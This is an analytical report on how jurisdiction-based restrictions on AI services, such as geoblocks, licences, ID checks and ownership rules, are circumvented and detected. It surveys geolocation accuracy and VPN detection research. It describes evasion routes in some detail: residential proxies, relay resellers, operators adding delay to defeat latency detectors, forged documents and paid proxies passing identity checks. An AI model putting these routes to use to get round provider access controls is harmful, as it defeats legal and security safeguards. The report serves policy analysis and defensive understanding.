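# How well jurisdiction-based restrictions on AI hold up against circumvention

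## What jurisdiction-based restrictions are and what counts as leakage

A jurisdiction-based restriction on artificial intelligence allows or denies access to a product according to the user's country, nationality or corporate ownership. Governments write some of these rules, and AI companies adopt others as their own policies. The rules cover chatbots, individual chatbot features, downloadable models, and the chips they all run on. Circumvention means obtaining a restricted product despite the rule, through methods such as disguising where a connection comes from, borrowing an account, buying from a reseller or shipping goods through a third country.

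How well a restriction holds up depends on how well a provider can tell where a user is and who is behind an account, and on how hard the people it shuts out are willing to try to get around it. Both vary a lot with the kind of rule.

### Kinds of restriction

The most familiar kind is region gating, a provider's own refusal to serve a product, model or feature to users in certain places. A geoblock is the technical check that enforces this refusal on an online service. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its services for software developers, and warns that anyone who accesses or offers access to those services elsewhere may lose their account. It keeps no separate list of excluded countries, so any place not on the list is excluded.

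A provider can also block one function instead of the whole product. In January 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, caused a global outcry by making sexualized images of women and children. According to the German broadcaster DW, xAI then geoblocked the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear in jurisdictions where such images are illegal. To do this, xAI has to know the user's location and the law that applies there.

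Governments can also block a foreign service themselves, usually by ordering domestic internet companies to stop carrying its traffic. Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok, the US broadcaster PBS reported. A government can do this without the provider's help, but it controls only the network inside its own borders.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so the developer can't block users at a login page and has to rely on the licence. Meta does not license the multimodal models in its Llama 4 family (models that handle images as well as text) to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there. The licence for Tencent's image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0 does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). A New York company therefore has no licence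 to run Tencent's model on a server in Frankfurt, but it may build a product on Llama 4 and sell it there, because Meta's restriction doesn't extend to customers of products built on its models.

Finally, a government can use export controls to forbid the transfer of goods, programs or technical knowledge abroad, or to require a licence for it. US law also counts releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, called a "deemed export", even inside the United States. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and that the company disabled both worldwide.

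### Four facts and the evidence for them

These rules depend on where the user is, the user's nationality, who owns the company, and where the goods end up. Good evidence of one of these facts can be almost useless for establishing another.

Services usually infer a user's location from their IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. This method, called IP geolocation, uses databases that match IP addresses to places. It estimates the location of the connection, which may differ from that of the person. A virtual private network (VPN), for example, sends traffic through a server elsewhere, so the service receives that server's address instead of the user's.

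Application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another, complicate matters further. A firm in Berlin can use an API to build an AI model into its own app. The model's provider then receives requests from the firm's servers and may learn nothing about the app's users. This may be why OpenAI's warning covers offering access as well as using it.

Providers therefore look for other signs of location. Users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, must be physically in a supported location and also need a phone number from one to log in, according to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that a payment method from outside its supported countries and territories will lead to a block. Phone numbers and payment methods are only indirect evidence of where a user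 is, since a phone number indicates where someone took out a contract, perhaps years ago, and a bank card indicates where they bank.

Restrictions define a user's location in different ways. Claude's rule concerns physical presence, so a German tourist in Shanghai may not use it during the trip. Meta's licence depends on domicile, a person's settled legal home, which two weeks abroad does not change. An IP address is some evidence of presence but rather weak evidence of domicile.

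Verifying nationality requires documents. An identity check, which banks call "know your customer" (KYC), verifies a customer by document, selfie or company records. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that users who went through one for Claude had to state which region their document came from, submit a photo of it and have their face scanned. A passport is strong evidence of citizenship but poor evidence of where its holder lives.

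Evidence of who owns a company comes from commercial registers and shareholder records, which some countries keep closed. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused any company, wherever it operates, if firms headquartered in unsupported regions own more than half of it, directly or indirectly. Two honest reviewers with the same records could disagree about indirect ownership. Suppose a parent in an excluded country holds 60% of a holding company, which in turn holds 60% of the customer. Multiplying the stakes gives the parent 36% of the customer, which is under the limit. But if the parent's majority stake counts as control of the holding company, the holding company's full 60% is attributed to the parent, which puts the customer over the limit.

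The destination of goods matters most for chips. The restriction depends on where a chip is months after the sale, and the evidence for that is shipping papers, the buyer's declarations and, occasionally, an inspection. Diversion means shipping a controlled good to an allowed country and then on to a forbidden one. The seller has little control over a chip once it has left the warehouse. By contrast, the provider of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's own servers and is used over the internet, can repeat its checks at every login and close an account it approved by mistake.

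### Leakage

Leakage is the amount of use that a restriction was meant to prevent but that still happens, divided by the amount that would have happened without the restriction. People often confuse it with the share of people who get around the restriction, or with the share of the capability that the barred party ends up with.

The share of people who get past a block can be very different from the share of use that does. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people in a blocked country would use a chatbot if they could. Of these, 950 would ask it ten questions a day, and the other 50 are programmers who each run software that would send it 1,000 requests a day. When a geoblock is introduced, the casual users give up and the programmers all find a way round it. Only 5% of the people get through, but they send 50,000 of the 59,500 daily requests that the country would have sent without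 the block, so leakage is 84%. Real numbers will differ, but such a skew is plausible wherever the heaviest users have the most to gain from getting round a block.

Capability can differ from both. The 50 programmers might have unreliable access, or a weaker model than the one they think they are paying for, so the country would have less of the capability than 84% suggests. Or one of them might use the answers for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. If the copy is good, all 1,000 people can use it, even after the programmers' accounts are closed. A user who loses one chatbot and switches to a legal rival doesn't add to leakage, but may still get most of the capability the restriction was meant to deny.

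Reports from Russia, which is not on Anthropic's list of supported countries, show how easily different measures of leakage can be confused. In November 2026 Anthropic may have cut off up to 90% of Russian residents' Claude accounts, according to industry representatives who spoke to the news agency TASS. ComNews' *До 90% владельцев аккаунтов Claude из России могли потерять доступ к сервису* (2026) reported the figure and specialists' prediction that interest in Chinese AI will grow. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures only accounts. One person may have held several, and a reseller may serve many customers through one surviving account.

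Sellers of unofficial access to foreign AI models hardly existed in Russia at the end of 2025, but there were about 50 by August 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Россияне начали тратить сотни миллионов на «подпольный» доступ к ИИ после блокировок* (2026). GPTunneL, a large Russian aggregator of AI services, estimated this grey market's turnover at 100 to 150 million roubles a month (roughly $1.2 to $1.8 million), compared with 700 million for legal suppliers. The estimate comes from one company assessing its own line of business, and it covers spending on foreign models in general, not the number of buyers or how much they used the access they bought.

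So the two figures do not contradict each other, and neither is a leakage rate. Calculating that rate would also require knowing how much Russians would have used these models without restrictions, which nobody can observe directly.

### False blocks

The opposite error is the false block, a refusal or ban applied to someone the rule allows. Some are trivial, as when a traveller who went online in an unsupported country may still get an "unsupported country" message from OpenAI after returning home. OpenAI advises clearing the browser's stored data, so data left over from the trip is probably the cause.

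Some blocks may wrongly deprive people of a tool they use for work. In October 2026 a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa wrote that Anthropic had closed his paid account immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport. Meduza found similar stories from Russians in Georgia and Armenia. New Zealand is on Anthropic's list of supported countries, and the company's policy doesn't restrict users by nationality. However, Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic does exclude employees of companies registered in Russia, even when they work abroad. A Russian passport holder in New Zealand could therefore be allowed or barred, depending on the employer. These reports come from the users themselves, and Anthropic had not commented on them. Some holders of Chinese passports passed the same check, so the passport alone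 may not have decided the outcome. Still, at least some of the bans look like false blocks, a predictable result of checking nationality when the rule depends on location and employer.

False blocks deserve as much attention as leakage because allowed users normally far outnumber barred ones. If a service has 100 million allowed users and one million people try to get in from excluded countries, a check that wrongly refuses 1% of the allowed users turns away a million of them, as many people as it was set up to stop. Tightening a given check generally lowers leakage and raises false blocks. At the extreme, switching the product off for everybody, as Anthropic did in June 2026, stops all barred use of the service but also refuses every allowed user.

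### What a restriction is for

How much leakage is tolerable depends on the purpose of the rule. A restriction may aim to deny a capability, delay it, raise its cost, or simply meet a legal duty.

Leakage of 20% may be acceptable for a company whose aim is to obey the law. xAI's geoblock on images is probably an example. Much depends on whether the law requires reasonable precautions or a particular result. If it requires precautions, a company that has taken them has complied even if some users get past the block.

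If the aim is to make access more expensive and difficult, the leakage figure should be reported with what users go through to get access. Those who use a reseller pay for access, put up with unreliable service and let a stranger handle their data. If the remaining fifth of use costs twice as much as it would have without the restriction, the restriction is working. If the aim is delay, the leakage figure needs a date. A rule that holds a rival back by two years has achieved its aim even if leakage eventually reaches 100%, provided the two years were worth having.

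When the aim is to deny a capability, much less leakage is tolerable, and who gets through can matter more than how many do. If the capability can be copied, one success may be enough, such as a leaked file of model parameters or enough of the model's answers to train an imitation. But if the aim is to keep out one military laboratory, a block that thousands of students evade every day has not failed as long as the laboratory stays out.

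One rule often serves several aims. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which extended the company's rule from where customers are located to who owns them, cited legal and regulatory risk, the chance that governments such as China's could compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and the use of distillation to catch up with American developers. The company also acknowledged that firms from restricted regions were still reaching its models, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. A 20% leakage from hobbyists would hardly affect any of these concerns except perhaps the legal one. If the same 20% came from one well-funded developer collecting answers as training data, the restriction could fail to prevent distillation while still serving the other aims tolerably well.

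## Inferring a user's country from the network connection

An online service usually starts with the user's IP address, because every connection has one and looking up its country takes almost no effort. For most people, the result is correct. The method fails when a user routes their connection through a machine in another country, and some of these machines are much harder to recognize than others.

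### From address to place

Unlike a telephone number, an IP address contains no country code. Five regional registries, each responsible for roughly a continent, allocate blocks of addresses to network operators such as broadband companies, universities and hosting firms. The operators then assign individual addresses to their customers, often for only a few days. Public registry records name the holder of each block and usually a country, but a company based in one country may use its addresses in another.

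Companies that sell geolocation databases combine several kinds of evidence. Marques and Gasser (2026), in *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*, list registry records, the routing announcements that networks exchange, measured delays, and geofeeds (files in which operators declare where they use their addresses). The companies group neighbouring addresses and assign one location to each group. When somebody connects, the service finds the group that contains their address and reads off the country.

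Much of the evidence that IP geolocation databases use comes from network operators. If an operator declares the wrong country in its geofeed, by mistake or on purpose, the error can end up in any database that has no delay measurements to check it against.

### Accuracy by country and by city

Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, tested four major databases in March 2026 on 37,302 observations from 175 countries. They had separate records of the true locations, some from measurement devices whose operators report their coordinates and the rest from schools that run internet speed tests. Each database put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country.

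Location within a country was much less reliable. Depending on the database, the median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. In Europe, 9 to 20% of locations were wrong by more than 100 km, compared with 53 to 61% in Asia and 66 to 72% in Africa. The free and commercial versions of one database, IP2Location, had the same median error of 186 km on mobile networks.

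Most of these errors are harmless for a restriction that follows national borders, since a database that misplaces an Indian user by 300 km normally still places them in India. They would matter a great deal for a rule that applied to a single US state. Even placing a user in the wrong country does no harm if the service supports both countries. Many of the European errors place users in a neighbouring country, and a user in Germany who is placed in France would lose access only if the service excluded France.

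The figure of under 1% probably understates how often databases get the country wrong, though. To get reliable true locations, Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in more than one place, because these were likely to be VPNs or shared connections. Those are the addresses a database is most likely to put in the wrong country.

Marques and Gasser instead checked whether each database's answer was physically possible, given how quickly the address had replied to signals from devices in known places. The country was possible for 93.6 to 98.7% of addresses in the older and more common format, IPv4, and for 80.7 to 89.0% in the newer IPv6. These percentages are upper limits on accuracy, because a possible location may still be wrong. The results look worse than those of Nabi and colleagues partly because many of the addresses belonged to routers and servers, which are harder to locate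 and which few people use to open a chatbot. Both authors work for IPinfo, the company whose database ranked first in their study.

*Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias* (2019) describes two tests of geolocation databases from 2011. One concluded that the databases could claim accuracy for countries but not for cities. The other concluded that none came close to the accuracy it claimed, even for countries.

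### Ordinary causes of error

Mobile carriers put many subscribers behind one public address, and the equipment that does this may be hundreds of kilometres from the phone. About 70% of the mobile address groups that Nabi and colleagues examined covered places more than 100 km apart. The inferred country is usually still correct, because carriers tend to keep this equipment in the country they serve. Roaming is the exception, because carriers commonly route a roaming customer's data through the home network. Claude's rule bars a German tourist in Shanghai, for example, but the tourist may still appear to be in Germany.

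Satellite companies can route a customer's traffic through a ground station in another country. Two of the databases in *Lost in the Prefix* placed 167 observations from Fiji, all on satellite links, in the United States.

Corporate networks cause a similar problem. A multinational may route all its offices' traffic through one security service, so that many people share a few addresses and staff in Nairobi reach the internet from a London address. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) examined one proxy service for businesses and found that, in 79% of the countries with heavy use, over 99% of its traffic came from addresses shared by very large numbers of users. A website that blocks heavily shared addresses as suspected VPNs would therefore block entire companies and many mobile customers.

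Finally, operators sell, lease and reassign blocks of addresses, and when a block moves to another country, a database lists the wrong country until somebody notices. Of the four database companies that Marques and Gasser compared, IPinfo publishes new data daily, MaxMind every weekday, IP2Location twice a month and DB-IP monthly. A service that relies on a monthly release, or fails to install it, could turn away legitimate users for weeks.

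### Recognizing a VPN

A VPN defeats geolocation even when the database is accurate, because the database gives the country of the VPN server instead of the user's. To counter this, the service has to work out that the address belongs to a relay.

The cheapest way to detect VPN users is to keep a list of addresses that belong to data centres, where most commercial VPN servers run. Registry records show which hosting companies hold those addresses. Few people browse the web from a data centre, so the provider of a consumer chatbot can block the addresses on the list without wrongly blocking many users. This is harder for an API provider, because its legitimate customers also run their programs in data centres. VPN companies can also move to new addresses, so providers have to keep updating their lists.

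Traffic patterns can also help reveal a VPN. A VPN wraps one encrypted connection inside another, and *Beyond RTT* (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xue and colleagues have used the resulting sequence of packets to identify relays. But this pattern appears between the user and the relay, where a broadband company or a government can observe it. A website receives only the traffic that leaves the relay, though it can still look for weaker signs, such as an unusually small maximum packet size, which VPN software often causes, or dozens of unrelated accounts on one address.

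### What delay can prove

Websites can also measure how long a device takes to reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives 30 milliseconds after the website sent its request, the signal travelled at most about 6,000 km there and back, so the device that replied must be within about 3,000 km. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay.

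A device can seem farther from a server than it is by delaying its reply, but it can't seem closer, because it can't answer a question before receiving it. (To prevent guessing, the server puts a new random number in each question and the reply has to repeat it.) A reply to a server in Frankfurt within 5 milliseconds proves that the device is within 500 km, which rules out Russia, whose nearest territory, Kaliningrad, is roughly 900 km away. A reply after 200 milliseconds only limits the distance to 20,000 km, half the circumference of the Earth, so the device could be anywhere, including in Frankfurt on a bad connection.

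The test can therefore prove only that a device is near, which makes it a poor way to catch people in excluded countries. A provider could instead admit only users who prove that they are near, but then honest users with slow connections would fail. For example, a geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 km above the equator. A question and its reply cover that distance four times, which takes at least 480 milliseconds even at the speed of light, so a customer in Paris with such a link could never show that he was in France.

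Measurements from several places narrow down a user's location. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes a method that checks a claimed location using three servers that form a triangle around it. The method can confirm that the user's browser is inside the triangle, so a smaller triangle gives a more precise answer. *VerLoc* (2021) reports locating several thousand machines on a real network with a median error of 60 km, and describes this as good enough for checking countries. However, those machines all ran software that took part in the measurement, which visitors to a website do not run. Proposals for checking the location of AI chips use the same arithmetic.

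### Comparing two delays

Delay is more useful for detecting a relay on the route. In *CalcuLatency*, Ramesh, Winter and colleagues (2024) built a system that times the same connection in two ways. It sends a basic network signal, or ping, which the machine at the visible address answers, and a message to the user's browser, which only the user's own device can answer. Without a relay, both replies take about the same time because they come from about the same place. With a VPN, the browser's reply takes longer because the message has to travel beyond the VPN server to the user.

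In one example, a person in India visits an American website through a VPN server in Canada. The ping takes 35 milliseconds and the browser message takes 250. The 215-millisecond difference reveals the relay, because an ordinary slow connection would delay both replies. Some networks ignore pings, so the system can instead send probes along the open connection and time the replies from machines on the route.

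Ramesh and colleagues set the threshold at a difference of 50 milliseconds. They tested 210 direct connections and 964 connections through VPNs or other proxies, some in their own test set-up and some from volunteers in 37 countries. The system wrongly flagged two of the direct connections, or 0.95%. One of those probably came from a volunteer who had forgotten that Apple's iCloud Private Relay was switched on. With so few direct connections, this result is compatible with a true error rate of about 0.1% to 3%.

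The reported share of missed VPNs is 2.9%, but this excludes servers within 650 miles (about 1,050 km) of the user, servers with false advertised locations and mislabelled tests. Without these exclusions, 14.1% of the VPN connections fell below the threshold, and 36.1% of the volunteers' VPN connections did. Excluding nearby servers makes sense for finding distant relays, but a nearby foreign server is just as useful for getting round a regional restriction. Helsinki is about 300 km from St Petersburg, and Seoul is less than 900 km from Shanghai. The 14.1% and 36.1% figures are therefore more relevant to regional restrictions, although slow international routes may make some of these short connections easier to detect than their distance suggests.

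Delay measurements can also show that a VPN company's servers are not where it says they are. In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (2018), Weinberg and colleagues used ping times to hosts in known places to estimate the locations of 2,269 proxy servers. Ramesh and colleagues found the same problem when they examined 14 server addresses that had escaped detection despite supposedly being more than 650 miles from the user. The VPN company advertised six of these as being in Latin America, but they answered pings from the US Midwest in 28 to 52 milliseconds, too quickly for the advertised locations.

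That conclusion is firmer for some countries than for others. Even at the full speed of light in fibre, a signal can reach a point at most 5,200 km away in a 52-millisecond round trip, and Chile and Argentina are much further away than that. For Mexico and the Bahamas, the conclusion may depend on the slower speed that Ramesh and colleagues assumed, about 133 km per millisecond, which reflects how internet traffic typically travels. The proportion with false locations, six out of 14 (43%), does not apply to VPN servers in general, because the researchers chose these addresses for their odd behaviour.

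False locations make little difference to a provider that excludes only a few countries, since it would admit a user from either Chile or Texas. They matter more when a single feature is illegal in one country, because the provider may apply the wrong country's law.

### Residential proxies

A residential proxy gets round the lists of data-centre addresses. The customer's request goes to the proxy company's gateway, then to a phone, computer or television box in somebody's home, and from there to the website. The website therefore receives the request from an ordinary household broadband connection. The geolocation database gives the correct town for the household, but the customer may be on another continent.

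Mi and colleagues studied the residential proxy trade in 2019, when it was still emerging, and device owners often didn't know they were part of it. The recruitment methods have since become well known. The Hacker News (2026) reported that IPIDEA, a Chinese company that Google called one of the world's largest residential proxy networks, paid app developers for each download of an app containing its code. Some people knowingly installed its software to earn money from their spare bandwidth. The company's operators also controlled free VPN apps that turned users' devices into relays for strangers' traffic. Some television boxes come with proxy software preinstalled.

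In January 2026 Google took legal action to remove dozens of internet domains that the residential proxy network IPIDEA used to control devices. Google said this reduced the number of devices available to the operators by millions, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). In July the FBI seized hundreds of domains associated with another network, NetNut, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). In November technology companies acted against XCPE, a network of infected television boxes that supplied addresses to several proxy companies. A Chinese manufacturer had shipped the boxes with the malware already installed, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

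These operations have hurt individual companies more than the proxy industry. In its account of the NetNut action, Google (2026) explained that proxy operators who lose their own devices start buying capacity from competitors, as happened after the action against IPIDEA. Google also said the industry appears to be growing fast. Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company that owns one of the proxy services whose software Google found on XCPE devices, received $130 million from a private equity firm in 2026, at a reported valuation of $3.6 billion.

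| Network | Reported size | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Bright Data | Over 72 million addresses in 195 countries | Cited by Ali and colleagues |
| IPIDEA | More than 6.1 million addresses, updated daily | The company's advertising, as reported by The Hacker News |
| NetNut | At least 2 million devices | Estimate by Google |
| XCPE | Over 1.3 million television boxes | Google's count, as reported by Krebs on Security |

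These numbers can't be added together because some count addresses and others count devices, and one device can use many addresses over a few months. Companies also resell each other's networks under different brand names (IPIDEA alone had 13), so the same television box may appear in several totals. Google expected the XCPE action to cut off at least 10 million more compromised devices, but these may also overlap with other networks. The networks clearly include millions of homes, and a customer who needs an address in a particular large country will probably find one.

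Blocking residential proxy addresses is difficult because real households use them too. Companies sell lists of these addresses. IPinfo's *Residential Proxy Database*, for example, gives the date IPinfo last saw an address in a proxy network and the share of days it appeared there. (Anthropic's logo is on the product page, presumably because it is a customer, though it may buy other data from IPinfo.) A provider that blocks every listed address also blocks families whose television box was infected before they bought it, but if it waits for repeated sightings, the proxy company may already have switched to other homes' connections.

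Comparing delays works against residential proxies as long as their operators don't try to hide. But an operator that controls the relay can delay the quick replies until they match the slow ones. Ramesh and colleagues assumed that users wouldn't have this control, although they thought their backup method might still catch some who did. When Ali and colleagues simulated operators who rescheduled their traffic, the share of proxy connections that delay-based methods detected fell from 99% to 8%. Researchers haven't yet observed proxy companies using such techniques, probably because few networks have given them a reason to.

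Ali and colleagues also developed a detector that uses other features of the traffic. When run at the website's end of the connection, it caught 98% of proxy connections and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of direct ones. It might do worse in practice, because they tested it on a single company's network and used scripts to generate the ordinary browsing for comparison.

Even an error rate of 0.2% can be a problem when proxies are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 connections to a chatbot comes through a residential proxy. Out of a million connections, the detector would catch 980 of the 1,000 proxied ones but also flag about 2,000 of the 999,000 direct ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged connections would be direct. If one connection in 100 were proxied, that share would drop to about 17%. A provider that doesn't know how common proxies are among its users can't tell what share of its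 flags are wrong, and would be unwise to ban accounts on this evidence alone.

### What the provider can conclude

The network connection gives the right country nearly every time for an honest user at home on a fixed line. That will often be enough for a company that aims to take reasonable precautions under the law. The connection does not show the user's nationality or employer, and it is less reliable for people who are travelling or who connect through a satellite or an employer's network.

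A provider can often detect a casual user's VPN, particularly if the server is in a known data centre or far from the user, but it usually can't tell where the user is. A large difference between the delay to the VPN server and the delay to the user suggests that the user is far from the server, but a poor connection between them could produce the same difference. The provider then has to decide how to treat VPN users in general, and Ramesh and colleagues cite earlier research in which most VPN users wanted privacy and security. Refusing all VPN users would stop many people in excluded countries but would also wrongly block a large number of others. Asking for other evidence of location is less strict, but it gives determined users another chance to get through.

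An organised reseller may not need to disguise its connection. A relay service, which forwards its customers' requests to a hosted model through its own accounts, can rent a server in a supported country and send everything from there. The database then locates the server correctly, the two delays match because the reseller's own program answers both signals, and a data-centre address is normal for an API customer. Customers in excluded countries connect to the reseller, and the model's provider never sees that part of the route. If the reseller uses consumer accounts instead, residential proxies can make them look like hundreds of unrelated households. To find such a business, the provider has to look at who opened the accounts, who pays for them and how they are used.

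## Inferring location, nationality and ownership from other evidence

A well-run reseller can make its connection look ordinary, so providers also collect evidence unrelated to the network. This includes the device's estimate of its position, the customer's phone number, bank card and passport, company records, and how people use the account.

### Device location

Outdoors, a phone can use GPS satellite signals to work out its position to within a few metres. Indoors, where those signals are weak, it can compare the Wi-Fi routers within range with a database of router locations. The operating system then passes the position to any app that has the user's permission. This position is far more precise than is needed to tell which country the phone is in, and an ordinary VPN doesn't change it.

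The position a device reports can be faked, because the user controls the device and software that gives apps a false position is common. Honest users also have to disclose which building they are in to a company that only needs to know the country. If someone refuses, the provider cannot tell whether they are protecting their privacy or hiding a restricted location. Most desktop computers have no GPS receiver, and for an API customer the position would usually be that of a server.

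A SIM card identifies the operator that issued it, and so the operator's country. The phone also receives a country code from the network it is using. For a German tourist in Shanghai, the card indicates Germany and the network indicates China. The network's country code is the relevant evidence for Claude's rule, but a laptop on hotel Wi-Fi provides neither that code nor SIM data.

### Location checks in online gambling

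US states that license online gambling probably impose the strictest location checks that ordinary consumers face. One reason is that the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 exempts bets made within a single state only if the state's rules require age and location checks reasonably designed to block minors and people outside the state. New Jersey requires operators to locate players when they log in and again at intervals the regulator approves.

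Several states have adopted GLI-33, a technical standard for sports-betting systems from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International. It requires a player to pass a location check before the first bet after logging in, and another before the next bet once 30 minutes have passed, unless the regulator sets a different interval. The system must use sources such as GPS, Wi-Fi and mobile networks, and must check for VPNs, fake-location apps, remote-control software and phones whose security the owner has disabled. It must also reject bets from one account in two places too far apart to travel between in the time.

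The whole margin of error around each location estimate has to lie inside the state. If a player is on the riverfront in Jersey City, about a mile from Manhattan, and the phone's estimate has a margin of 2 km, part of the circle is in New York, so the system refuses the bet even though the player is in New Jersey. The standard allows false blocks like this in order to keep out people in New York. It is less strict about how often location must be checked, so a player driving at 100 km/h can travel almost 50 km between two checks.

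None of these checks stops a person inside the state from betting for someone outside it, because the phone, its location and the person holding it are all genuine. New Jersey's regulator has penalized a sportsbook over bets placed in the state for a customer in Florida. Such penalties show that the checks sometimes fail, but not how often. The checks may also seem to work partly because gamblers in states without legal online betting can use unlicensed offshore sites, which is often easier than deceiving a licensed one.

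AI companies would find it hard to copy the location tracking that sportsbooks use. A sportsbook risks its licence if it is careless, and it can withhold winnings from a customer found to have been in the wrong state. A chatbot provider can't take back an answer once the user has seen it. Gamblers have also come to accept constant tracking as a condition of play, but people who use a chatbot for office work may not.

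### App stores, phone numbers and payment cards

Apple and Google assign each app-store account to a country, and a provider can withhold its app from the stores of countries it doesn't serve. An account's country mostly indicates where somebody opened the account or has a payment method. A Brazilian who moves to Portugal may stay on a Brazilian account for years to keep existing subscriptions. The restriction also doesn't stop people from using the same chatbot in a web browser.

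Phone numbers are only slightly better. According to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, new Claude users must confirm a phone number from a supported country by entering a six-digit code sent by text message. This proves that someone who could read messages to that number took part in opening the account, but it is no evidence of where that person was or who has used the account since.

The first digits of a payment card identify the bank that issued it and usually the bank's country. Cards are somewhat stronger evidence than phone numbers, because banks check their customers' identities and a subscription needs a working card every month. But migrants and foreign students often keep their old bank, and free accounts don't involve a card. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, many developers in China reach Claude with foreign phone numbers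 and foreign credit cards. Phone and card checks may well put off casual users, but they don't stop people willing to go to some trouble.

### Identity documents

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that the checks apply to free and paid consumer accounts. In the week they began, the co-founder of an AI start-up in Beijing lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, though he told The Information he didn't know whether the new checks were the reason. He switched to Codex from OpenAI, which also excluded China but didn't ask for identification.

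Users asked to verify their identity must photograph an original government document, such as a passport or driving licence, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out scans, screenshots and digital identity cards, and says the process usually takes under five minutes. A contractor, Persona, collects and keeps the images, which Anthropic can view when necessary, for instance to review an appeal.

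An identity check that works as intended shows that a person resembling the photograph was holding a genuine document at the time, but not where that person lives or who will use the account later.

Most honest users lose a few minutes and some privacy, since the check involves a template of their face, which counts as biometric data. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes others who couldn't change the document type they had selected, and support pages that kept redirecting them.

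One of the two main ways to defeat the check is to forge the document or the face. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, describes Chinese-language forums that discuss AI services for making false documents. Forum members complain about the quality and warn that the operators may be collecting their customers' photographs. Persona's own figures suggest that most fraud is cruder. In the first half of 2026, Persona analysed over 27 million selfies that it had rejected as fraudulent for companies in various industries, and 76.5% of the attempts involved no AI-generated images. These figures cover only the attempts Persona caught, so good AI forgeries could be under-represented.

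The other way to pass an identity check is to pay a real person with a real passport to complete it. The Indonesian outlet Tirto.id described a post on the Chinese social network RedNote in which a user claimed to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 km from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to complete the identity check for accounts he would then resell. Nobody has confirmed that any such deal was completed, but the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for accounts in Indonesians' names, at 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $340) depending on the subscription. Antipov notes that the sellers gave no guarantee against a later ban. Even a perfect forgery detector would pass the villager, because the document and the face are both genuine. The provider could detect the deal only afterwards, from how the buyer uses the account or by asking for another selfie when the villager is no longer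 around.

### Nationality, residence and employer

Russians in New Zealand, Georgia and Armenia reported losing access to Claude after uploading their passports. Their cases show what can go wrong when a provider relies on a passport, which is good evidence of nationality but not of location. The man in New Zealand had neither citizenship nor permanent residence there, and Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before it closed his account. A user in Georgia published a letter, apparently from Anthropic's security team, that attributed his ban to "a large number of signals" that staff had reviewed, but didn't specify them. Meduza also described a user whose appeal failed and who could only export his data from his account.

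Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone leads to a ban. Outcomes for Chinese passport holders have varied, which supports this caution. EconoTimes reported that one user said they passed a review on 31 October, faced another on 12 November and then lost the account, while others passed and kept using Claude.

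Another possible explanation is that some of these people opened their accounts from an unsupported location, which Anthropic lists as a reason for a ban after verification. A Russian who signed up in Moscow and later moved to Tbilisi might be banned for this even though Georgia is supported. Earlier use through a VPN, or an employer in Russia, could also have counted against some of them. It is hard to know how common any of this is, because people who pass a check without trouble seldom write about it.

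Whatever the cause in each case, four invented people show how a passport can mislead under Anthropic's rule.

| Person | Under Anthropic's rule | What the passport alone suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Russian in New Zealand, employed by a local firm | Allowed | Barred |
| Russian in New Zealand, working remotely for a Moscow company | Barred | Barred |
| Canadian living in Shanghai | Barred | Allowed |
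| Singaporean in Singapore, employed by a subsidiary of a Chinese company | Barred at work | Allowed |

Checking the passport gives the right answer only for the second person, and only by coincidence. A visa or residence permit would be better evidence of residence, but it would not reveal the Moscow employer either. A passport would have been good evidence under the US order of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, because that order depended on nationality.

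### Company ownership

To check whether barred companies own more than half of a customer, a reviewer uses the customer's registration number to obtain its list of shareholders. For each shareholder that is a company, the reviewer finds out where it has its headquarters and who owns it, then does the same for its owners, until reaching individuals or a company whose headquarters location is enough to determine whether it is barred. The reviewer then adds up the stakes held by barred companies.

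Suppose a Singaporean founder owns 45% of a software firm in Singapore, a company in Shenzhen owns 30% and an investment company in Beijing owns 25%. Neither Chinese shareholder has a majority, but together they own 55%, which puts the firm over the limit. If the Beijing company holds its 25% through a company in the British Virgin Islands, whose shareholders are not public, the reviewer can prove only 30% Chinese ownership. The provider then has to accept the customer's word or refuse service until the customer produces private documents, which an honest small firm may not have readily available.

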